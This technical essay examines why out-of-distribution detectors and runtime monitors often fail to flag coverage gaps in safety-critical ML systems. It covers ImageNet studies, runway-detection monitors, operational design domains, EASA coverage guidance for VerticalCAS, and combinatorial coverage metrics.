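
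Classifiers can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly uncertain which label to give. Uncertainty separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about close-up pictures of striped surfaces, which were new to them, as about familiar images. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

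The researchers tested how well the features could separate familiar from unfamiliar images by training a separate classifier on examples of both. A detector in real use has no examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive, so they treat this classifier's score as an upper limit for any feature-based check. Even for the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUC was more than five points below perfect. The limit is approximate because the classifier was linear, and one with a curved boundary might have scored higher.

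Irrelevant features were often a larger problem. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved the Mahalanobis check by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on other sets, so a developer can't choose the best directions without knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

Known remedies have the same difficulty. One is to add an "other" class and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then correctly labelled bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Another, outlier exposure, trains the model to be uncertain about a large collection of unrelated images. This improved detection on most test sets, but reduced accuracy by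 more than 10% on altered images of known classes.

The argument is less convincing against density estimates. Li and colleagues want the probability that an input came from some other distribution. By Bayes' rule, this depends on p(x|OOD)/p(x), where p(x) is the density of familiar inputs and p(x|OOD) that of unfamiliar ones, so p(x) alone is not enough. In their example, familiar values have a mean of 0 and unfamiliar ones a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for familiar values gives an AUC of about 0.86, because it also flags very low values. A badly wrong density, centred far below zero, gives 0.92 because it treats higher values as less familiar.

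But the absurd density does better only because we know that the unfamiliar values are high. Here, an input counts as out-of-distribution if the development data have almost no cases near it, and p(x) is the right quantity for that definition. Its problems are then practical but serious. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly at recognising close-up textures as new, and often reconstructed them accurately from noisy versions. The result also depends on how finely the model divides the inputs. If a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 of dog, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a density that distinguishes breeds would make every dog look suspicious.

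Li and colleagues also object to using disagreement between models to detect unfamiliar inputs, because with enough familiar data the plausible models all agree, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They found that more data made detection worse when they fitted a simple final layer to fixed features. But the models all agree only if the data determine every parameter. The blood-pressure trial left the interaction d undetermined, so models with different values of d would keep disagreeing about patients on both drugs, however many patients the trial had. The developer has to include those alternatives, though, and a simple layer on fixed features allows few of them.

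The experiments are good evidence against relying on a classifier's confidence or features alone. Most of these checks still did better than chance, and the researchers found that networks trained on larger and more varied collections generally did better. But some of the best results came from networks whose earlier training had included the supposedly new images.

### Known classes in unfamiliar conditions

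Detectors may also respond to the wrong kind of difference. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) assembled 31,807 photographs of 637 classes absent from the standard ImageNet training set. They drew the photographs from the larger ImageNet collection to keep the style of photograph the same, and removed doubtful classes by hand, such as violas, which people easily confuse with the violins in the training set.

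They then tested whether detectors gave these new objects higher alarm scores than familiar objects, including familiar objects drawn or painted in unfamiliar styles. The table shows the AUC, as a percentage, for three of the nine detectors:

| Familiar classes shown as | Highest probability | Feature distance | ViM (combines features and outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 79.8 | 64.8 | 79.8 |
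| Artistic renditions | 48.0 | 37.8 | 35.9 |
| Sketches | 46.4 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

A score below 50% means that a detector is more likely to flag a sketch of a known object than a photograph of a new one. The more elaborate detectors were especially prone to this. On ordinary photographs, none of them scored even one point higher than the highest-probability check.

A detector's response to style can be unrelated to whether the classifier is right. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky enlarged a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still identified it with 98% confidence. The detector ViM rated the original photograph as more familiar than over 99% of the new-class images, but the enlarged one as more familiar than only 62% of them. Feature distance flagged blurred images even when the network was untrained and had random parameters, so part of the response does not depend on the training data.

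Detectors respond to unfamiliar conditions, which may be useful because most of the unfamiliar inputs in earlier sections, like the infant's spleen, belong to known classes. But an alarm might mean either a harmless change in lighting or a patient on whom the tool fails.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should accept known classes in new conditions. In one of their tests, a model learns to recognise COVID-19 from one source of chest X-rays. The detector should accept chest X-rays from other hospitals and flag X-rays of bones. Their method estimates the density of an image's features and divides it by the density of its style, so that contrast and lighting cancel out. The method assumes that content and style vary independently.

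Accepting the other hospitals' X-rays is sensible if the model remains accurate on them. But the same rule would accept the infant's scan, on which models trained only on adults did badly. Developers therefore have to decide which changes in conditions are harmless, and check that decision with labelled cases.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them while flagging 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs:

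| | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of familiar inputs. If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, 68% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

Real detectors often do worse than this. In tests by Li and colleagues, detectors with the same 5% false-alarm rate caught, on average, only about a third of the unfamiliar images. If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, about 6% of such a detector's alarms would be correct. AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The Good-Turing estimate gives a developer a rough idea of how often inputs will be of kinds that the development data missed by chance.

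### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A model may still give a correct answer for an input correctly identified as unfamiliar. The software that outlined lungs, for example, was almost as accurate on teenagers as on adults before anyone adapted it. A model's predictions can be right in a gap in its development data if the relation it learned also holds there. The check cannot establish whether it does, because it compares inputs, not outcomes.

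In their landing study, Dario and colleagues trained runway-detection software on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It was wrong on 20.2% of the test images by a strict standard for locating the runway. Besides the two sets of range limits, they used a third monitor that flags an image if the network's internal values for a detected runway fall outside boxes drawn around the values from correct detections in training.

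Their results imply the following percentages:

| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 20.2 |
| Position and attitude limits | 20.5 | 22 | 19.6 |
| Image-property limits | 19.1 | 21 | 19.9 |
| Internal-feature boxes | 10.6 | 38 | 18.1 |
| All three | 40.8 | 24 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the software's errors, but also 39% of the images it had handled correctly. With random rejection, about 20% of the rejected images would have been errors. The range limits did hardly better than that, while the feature boxes were clearly more selective. Dario and colleagues describe the monitors as complementary because their benefits nearly add up, but the benefits of random rejection would nearly add up too. The position limits are there to enforce the stated operating conditions rather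 than to find errors. The researchers also conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for a safety-critical system.

They then altered the images. Under moderate fog, the software's error rate rose only from 20% to 26%, but the image-property limits rejected 79% of the images. With a moderate frosted blur, the error rate nearly doubled to 39%, yet the limits rejected only 19%, the same share as for clear images. The blur evidently barely changed the four measured properties. With moderate random noise, the software failed on 60% of the images and the limits rejected all of them, so the limits work well for some kinds of damage.

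The feature boxes did poorly under the strongest noise. The software was wrong on 82% of those images, and the monitor rejected 13%. This may be because the monitor only examines runways that the software detects, so it has nothing to check when the software finds none.

Guérin and colleagues prefer monitors that detect errors directly. Even such a monitor may recognise familiar errors but miss new ones in a coverage gap, and developers have no labelled cases from the gap to test it on. A novelty alarm is still useful there because it warns that nobody has tested the system on such an input.

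### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to decline to answer. This works when a missing answer does little harm. For example, software that outlines organs can leave an infant's scan blank, and an expert can draw the outlines by hand. It does not work for software driving a car at speed, which has to keep steering.

Yang, Zhou and Liu recommend handing rejected images to people. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 590 alarms calculated above would need 49 hours, or about 31 minutes for every unfamiliar input found. A hospital might accept that for radiotherapy. But the reviewer also needs relevant experience and enough time to respond to each alarm. A pilot who is handed control just before touchdown may not have that time. After hundreds of false alarms, reviewers may also start approving the model's answers without looking closely. Hiding the answer until they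 have made their own judgement could help.

The system can also fall back on a simpler method, but that method must not depend on the same incomplete data. A second network trained on the same adult scans would be a poor choice for an infant. A rule based on anatomy, like the one that corrected the breathing-tube model in Bangkok, is more likely to work. In a vehicle, the fallback may be a cautious action, such as slowing down or breaking off a landing.

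A fallback is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm it causes. Suppose the model is wrong on half of all unfamiliar inputs and 2% of familiar ones, whether or not the detector flags them. If 16% of alarms are correct, the model is wrong in about 10% of flagged cases. A fallback that always prevents the error is worthwhile if the error would do more than about ten times as much harm as the fallback. A crash is vastly worse than a second approach, but breaking off a landing has risks of its own, so frequent false alarms can reduce the benefit.

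A camera also supplies many images during one landing. If each image had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 images would be 99.4%. Real errors and alarms tend to persist from one image to the next, so the real chance would probably be lower, but designers still need a rule for how many alarms in a row should end the approach.

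## Measuring and extending coverage before use

A monitor can flag an unfamiliar input only after it arrives. Developers can also look for gaps before anyone uses the system by listing the conditions it is meant for and checking which of them their data include.

### Writing down the conditions

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where an ODD might restrict a car to motorways in daylight. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe two parts of an ODD. The taxonomy lists the parameters, such as an aircraft's altitude, and their permitted ranges. The ontology states how the parameters depend on each other, such as how a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn.

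The ontology determines which combinations count as possible. Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to operate between −10 and 35°C on dry, wet or icy ground. The ranges alone would permit ice at 30°C, so developers add a rule that ice occurs only below 3°C, which saves them from looking for test cases that cannot exist. But a wrong rule can do more harm than a missing one. Ice can remain in the shade after the air has warmed to 5°C, and under this rule nobody would test the robot in those conditions.

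Experts usually write the ODD, and they find the dependencies hard to specify for something as complicated as weather. Christensen and colleagues instead derive the ODD from recorded cases, using

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x))

where αᵢ(x) is 1 at the i-th recorded case and falls towards 0 with distance from it. If one recorded case gives an input a value of 0.61, two such cases give it 0.85. The input belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. An ODD drawn this way cannot reveal a coverage gap, because conditions missing from the data fall outside it automatically. It shows where the developers have evidence, and they still have to compare that with where people will use the system.

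### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that the test data must be sufficiently complete and representative across the whole operational design domain (ODD). Data are complete if they include the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs. EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into hypercubes, boxes with one dimension for each parameter, and examining the data in each box.

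The guidance does not specify how small the boxes should be or how many cases each one needs. Two parameters with five bins each make 25 boxes, but ten such parameters make 9,765,625 (5^10). Even if a million test cases each fell in a different box, about 90% of the boxes would be empty.

Wider bins reduce the number of boxes but can hide a gap. If age has only the bins "under 18" and "18 and over", scans of teenagers alone can fill the first bin. The adult lung-outlining program did far worse on children under two than on teenagers, so a full bin would be little evidence of how well a program works on infants.

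### Reducing the number of boxes

In their April 2026 paper, Stefani and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or is only a statistical tendency.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety.
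5. Calculate the share of the remaining boxes that contain at least one test case. If it is below 100%, turn the empty boxes into new tests and repeat.

They applied the method to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. It has five inputs:

| Input | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 100 | 100 |
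| Own vertical speed | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | 32 | 1 |
| Seconds to closest approach | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 | 1 |
| Boxes in total | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The researchers then removed encounters that could not lead to a near collision, which they defined as a vertical separation below 100 feet. The aircraft can climb or descend by at most 53.3 feet per second, so with t seconds left, only altitude differences up to 100 + 53.3t feet matter. With ten seconds left, that is 633 feet. They also removed encounters in which the two aircraft were moving apart. Together, these rules cut the number of boxes by 60%, to 76,416.

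The available data came from earlier simulations that nobody had designed for coverage. Their 1.97 million rows covered 6,455 of the 192,000 boxes (3.4%) and 2,001 of the final 76,416 (2.6%). The percentage fell because more than two thirds of the covered boxes were removed.

Stefani and colleagues claim that their reduction discards no combination relevant to safety. This is plausible for the altitude rule, which follows from how fast the aircraft can move, but doubtful for combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart. An aircraft descending just below an intruder is moving away from it, but would turn back toward it if the software wrongly told it to climb. A test is needed to rule out that error.

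The claim also cannot apply to the step that removed the most boxes. Fixing the previous advice and the intruder's vertical speed eliminated 99.7% of them, although real intruders climb and descend. The researchers justify fixing the vertical speed by noting that the simulated intruder always flew level. The data could have fallen in at most about 0.1% of the original 55 million boxes.

The study shows how to list untested conditions explicitly, in this case as 74,415 boxes. The researchers did not then test these boxes, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. They also note that a box counts as covered after a single test, even if the system's advice was wrong.

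### Matching the data to expected use

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, August 2026), from the same group, describes how developers can check whether a dataset is representative. They choose a target distribution for each parameter, preferably from real operations. Without operational data, they use representative simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement, in that order of preference. They then compare the dataset with the target, bin by bin.

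EASA's guidance mentions the chi-squared test, which uses

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose the target is an even split between two bins and the data are split 51% to 49%. χ² is 0.04 with 100 cases and 400 with a million. The usual test rejects anything above 3.84, so only the larger dataset fails, even though the mismatch is the same size. In the researchers' data, the test rejected even a parameter whose distribution was almost exactly as intended.

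They therefore used two other measures. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), which is 0.02 for both datasets in the example. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = Σ P ln(P/Q)

where P is a bin's share of the target and Q is its share of the data. D rises steeply when the data lack something the target includes. Since an empty bin would make it infinite, the researchers gave such bins a share of one in a million. A bin that should hold 1% of the data but holds none then adds 0.09, and six of them are enough to exceed 0.5, the proposed level for failure.

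| VerticalCAS input | Bins with data | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 89.7% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Own vertical speed | 64.4% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Seconds to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |

By the paper's thresholds, altitude fails on D but is "good" on V. Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to D's sensitivity to empty bins, but their values of V seem too small for their formula. When two distributions are close, D is about V²/2. In a companion system that advises turns, V for the time to closest approach is 0.0060, which implies a D of about 0.00002. The paper reports 0.0019, about a hundred times as much. Dividing χ² by 99 (the number of bins minus one) as well as by n would explain this. If so, the correct V for altitude is about 1.7, which clearly fails, and the two measures agree.

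The failure may still be due more to the target than to the data. The researchers assumed a broad bell curve for altitude, but they acknowledge that real encounters concentrate near small altitude differences. The same data might fit a target based on recorded flights much better.

A representative dataset may also be incomplete. If 0.5% of a hospital's patients are infants, a representative sample of 1,000 patients contains about five infants, too few to measure accuracy on them reliably. Adding 200 more infants would make the sample unrepresentative, so developers can keep two test sets, one that matches expected use for measuring average accuracy and another with enough cases from each rare group to test that group separately.

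### Covering pairs of values

Requiring data in every box may be stricter than EASA intends. The August paper interprets one of the agency's objectives as anticipating coverage of parameter pairs. At the original resolution, the five inputs of VerticalCAS have 19,280 pairs of bins, compared with 55 million boxes.

The idea of covering combinations of inputs comes from software testing. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) cites a series of studies in which one or two parameters caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. Testing all pairs of parameter values should therefore find most faults with a small fraction of the tests needed to cover every combination.

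The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset is the fraction of all possible combinations of t factors' values that the dataset contains. With five factors of four values each, there are ten ways to choose two factors, and each choice has 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 pairs. There are also ten ways to choose three factors, with 64 combinations each, which makes 640 triples. All five factors together have 4^5, or 1,024, combinations.

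Each test case contains ten pairs, so 16 cases chosen so that no pair repeats, which is possible, cover all 160. Each case also contains ten triples, so the same 16 cases cover 160 of the 640 triples, or 25%. They cover only 1.6% of the full combinations. A claim of "100% coverage" therefore means little without the value of t. The invented patients who took either none or exactly two of three drugs also covered every pair of values, but not the combination of all three drugs.

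Even careful test sets can miss pairs of input values. Kuhn and colleagues measured the coverage of nearly 7,500 tests that engineers had written for a NASA spacecraft and found that some pairs were missing. Tests written by hand for the rail company Bombardier covered 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of combinations of six.

Testing pairs of conditions may not be enough for a trained model. The evidence about failures comes from conventional software, where a combination that triggers a fault usually does so every time. An image classifier may recognise one photograph of a bicycle in the rain and fail on the next, so a single test case per pair is weak evidence that the model handles that pair.

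### Comparing training data with data from use

Developers who have some data from the place of use don't need to list every possible combination. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing the two datasets directly. If S is the set of t-way combinations in the training data and T is the set in the data from use, the measure is

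|T \ S| / |T|

where T \ S contains the combinations in T that are not in S. If the data from use contain 200 pairs of values and 30 of them are absent from the training data, the result is 15%. A pair that occurs in one image counts as much as a pair that occurs in thousands. The missing mass, by contrast, weights each unseen kind by its probability.

The researchers tried the measure on software that detects aeroplanes in satellite images of California. Kuhn reports in *Assured Autonomy* that they used 21,151 images from the south of the state and 10,849 from the north, described by 12 features with three bins each. A model trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, a drop that Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) call significant in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*. A model trained on the smaller northern set did not get worse on the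 southern images.

The set difference fits this pattern. About 12% of the pairs in the northern images were missing from the southern ones, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern ones. The northern dataset therefore covered more of the other's pairs, despite being smaller. This illustrates how the number of images can mislead, but it compares only one pair of regions, so any measure that differed between the two directions would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly.

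### Does the measure predict errors?

In a larger test, reported in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and its region on a map of images produced by another network.

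| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in rotated images but not in upright ones | Pairs in upright images but not in rotated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The share of new pairs, which is the measure that matters for coverage gaps, is hardly related to accuracy. Accuracy follows the reverse difference, which is the share of training pairs that do not occur in the rotated images. This is an odd explanation of error, since the absence of other familiar combinations should not make a model fail on an image. For example, a test set containing one familiar image a thousand times would have a very high reverse difference but might produce no errors. The reverse difference probably serves here as a rough measure of how much the images have changed overall.

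The results for individual images are better evidence. At 30°, the network was right on 76% of the images whose pairs had all occurred in training and on 51% of those with at least one new pair. At 60°, the figures were 31% and 10%. Images with new pairs were therefore harder for the network. But only 375 of the 10,000 images at 30° had a new pair, so more than 90% of the errors at that angle occurred on images that counted as covered.

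Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, extended the research to six datasets, including measurements of wine, rice and tumours. They again used the reverse difference, comparing the training data with the test cases a classifier got right and, separately, with those it got wrong. They found a difference between the two groups in almost every case and concluded that the measure can anticipate error.

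The sizes of the groups could produce this result on their own. A test set for the wine data has about 36 cases, and the most accurate classifier got about five of them wrong. With 13 features in five bins each, there are 1,950 possible pairs, and five cases can contain at most 390. The misclassified group therefore lacks most of the training pairs however ordinary its members are. Group size could also explain why the difference between the groups grew with accuracy, since a more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer cases. The difference was close to zero only for a classifier with 48% accuracy, for which the two groups were almost the same size. Showing that the combinations themselves matter would require comparing groups of equal size. The digit tests don't have this problem, because every rotated set contained 10,000 images.

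### Disputes over what to count

In 2019 Li, Ma, Xu and Cao objected that most possible combinations never occur and that, for neural networks, most are artificial inputs designed to fool the model. They also found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues reply that the set difference counts only combinations that occur in real data, which avoids the first problem. They also claim that their digit results refute the finding of no correlation. That claim is too strong, because Li and colleagues measured coverage of a network's internal values, not of factors describing the images.

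Counting only observed combinations can miss others that are possible. Kuhn and colleagues describe a small simulation of an automated vehicle that includes snow under clouds and dry roads in sunshine, but no snow in sunshine. That combination will eventually occur, but the set difference omits it if neither dataset includes it. Developers therefore have to decide whether an absent combination is impossible or just unobserved, and they cannot determine this from the data alone.

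The result also depends on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the region on the image map, the correlation with accuracy disappeared, because darkness and closed loops hardly change when a digit is rotated. They could add the missing factor because they had rotated the images themselves. A developer who doesn't know what will differ in use can't identify a missing factor this way. In the driving study, a list of traffic patterns left out which side of the road people drive on. Two of the four factors for the digit images also require the correct label, so nobody could calculate them for unlabelled images in use.

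Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, let a network find the factors. They train it to compress images into a short list of numbers, divide the range of each number into bins, and count the combinations of bins that a test set covers. They first use a detector to remove unrealistic inputs, which answers the objection that artificial images inflate coverage. They report that test sets with higher coverage contained more inputs that revealed faults.

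This method helps find variety that nobody thought to list. But both the compressing network and the detector learn from the training data, so they share its gaps. If the training scans show only adults, the detector may reject an infant's scan as unrealistic, and the coverage report would omit the case that most needs testing. People who know where the system will be used still have to supply the cases left out by rule.

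### Filling the gaps

Developers can use a list of gaps to decide what to collect next. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) applies the set difference to labelled and unlabelled data, so that experts can label the cases that add new combinations. Targeted collection usually takes far less work than collecting more of everything. If infants make up 0.5% of scans, a hospital needs about 40,000 random scans to get 200 of infants, but it can select 200 directly from its records by date of birth.

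Choosing only the strangest cases can backfire. When Cody and colleagues retrained their network only on rotated digits with new pairs, its accuracy did not improve. Mixing 50 or 100 such digits into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Sampling more broadly from the regions where new pairs occurred did help. Cody and colleagues measured average accuracy, so the odd cases may have improved results on similar ones. Still, a developer who finds a gap at age one should probably collect scans of ordinary infants as well as the most unusual ones.

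Simulation can fill boxes even faster, and it is the only safe way to test a near collision. But a simulator can generate a new input without generating the correct outcome for it. VerticalCAS depends largely on speeds and distances, which physics predicts well, so simulated encounters are good evidence about the geometry, but they are much weaker evidence about how quickly a frightened pilot will respond. The airline simulators that held the elevator's effect constant beyond 20° could have filled every box above that angle with wrong answers.

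A simulator therefore has its own ODD, set by the conditions in which someone has compared it with reality. Simulated values for the empty corner of the aerodynamic data are still not measurements. Developers should record separately which boxes contain real cases, which contain simulated cases within the simulator's tested conditions, and which contain simulated cases outside them.

### Expanding in small steps

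When no existing data cover a condition, engineers can approach it gradually. Test pilots do this to extend an aircraft's flight envelope. One danger at high speed is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can break the structure. At each speed, engineers measure the damping (how quickly a small vibration dies away) and compare it with their prediction before the pilot flies faster.

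Suppose the damping is 6.0% at 300 knots, 5.5% at 320 and 5.0% at 340. Extrapolating the trend gives 4.5% at 360. The test plan requires the team to stop if damping falls below 3% or is more than one point below the prediction. At 360 knots they measure 3.2%, which is above the fixed limit but 1.3 points below the prediction, so they stop. They need to understand what their model left out before they continue.

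The steps have to be small compared with the distance over which a safe outcome can become dangerous. If damping could collapse within five knots, steps of 20 knots would be reckless. It also matters that the team wrote the stopping rule in advance, when nobody was under pressure to finish. After the shuttle launch at 53°F damaged field joints, a rule against colder launches until engineers had explained and fixed the damage would have ruled out the launch at 31°F.

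The same approach can work for software if experts check a sample at each step. Suppose a hospital extended the adult lung-outlining program to progressively younger patients, stopping if the mean Dice score fell below 90. The program scored 93.8 on patients aged 11 to 18, so the hospital would continue. On children aged 2 to 11 it scored 83.2, so the hospital would stop before reaching the infants, on whom it scored 36.8.

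Scores and damping both give a warning before the worst failure. Counting failures is much slower, because by the rule of three a team would need about 300 trials without failure at every step to show that the failure rate is below 1%. Small steps also require a factor with ordered values, such as age or speed. There is no intermediate step between patients who don't drink well water and those who do. For such a group, a hospital can start with a few closely supervised patients, which limits the harm but gives no advance warning. For combinations, testing each factor separately never covers cases where both are high, so the plan has to raise both together in small amounts.

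### Narrowing the permitted use

Developers can also exclude a gap from the ODD instead of filling it. For example, a label might limit software to adults, or a launch rule might set a minimum temperature. Such limits take effect immediately and require no new data.

It also raises the coverage percentage without any new tests. If the data cover six of ten age bands, a developer can report 60% coverage, or exclude the other four bands and report 100%. The higher figure is fair only if the system isn't used for those ages. Treating every intruder as flying level is a legitimate restriction for VerticalCAS only if pilots don't rely on the system when an intruder climbs. They may need it most then, so more testing would be the better choice.

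A restriction works best when someone can check it in use and has another way to handle the excluded cases. A runtime monitor can enforce a limit on age or temperature, but not on anything that isn't recorded. In radiotherapy, experts can outline a child's organs by hand, but a doctor whose child patient needs a drug may have no alternative tested on children. The restriction then moves the risk from the developer to the doctor and patient without reducing it.

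A restriction on use can be temporary. Suppose a hospital limits its outlining software to adults and takes 10,000 scans a year, of which 5% show children. If an expert needs half an hour to outline each child's scan, the restriction adds 250 hours of work a year. The hospital can use the resulting 500 expert outlines to retrain the software and to test it separately in each age band. It could then lower the minimum age one band at a time. Extending use to infants may take longer, because only a few dozen of the 500 scans may show a child under two.
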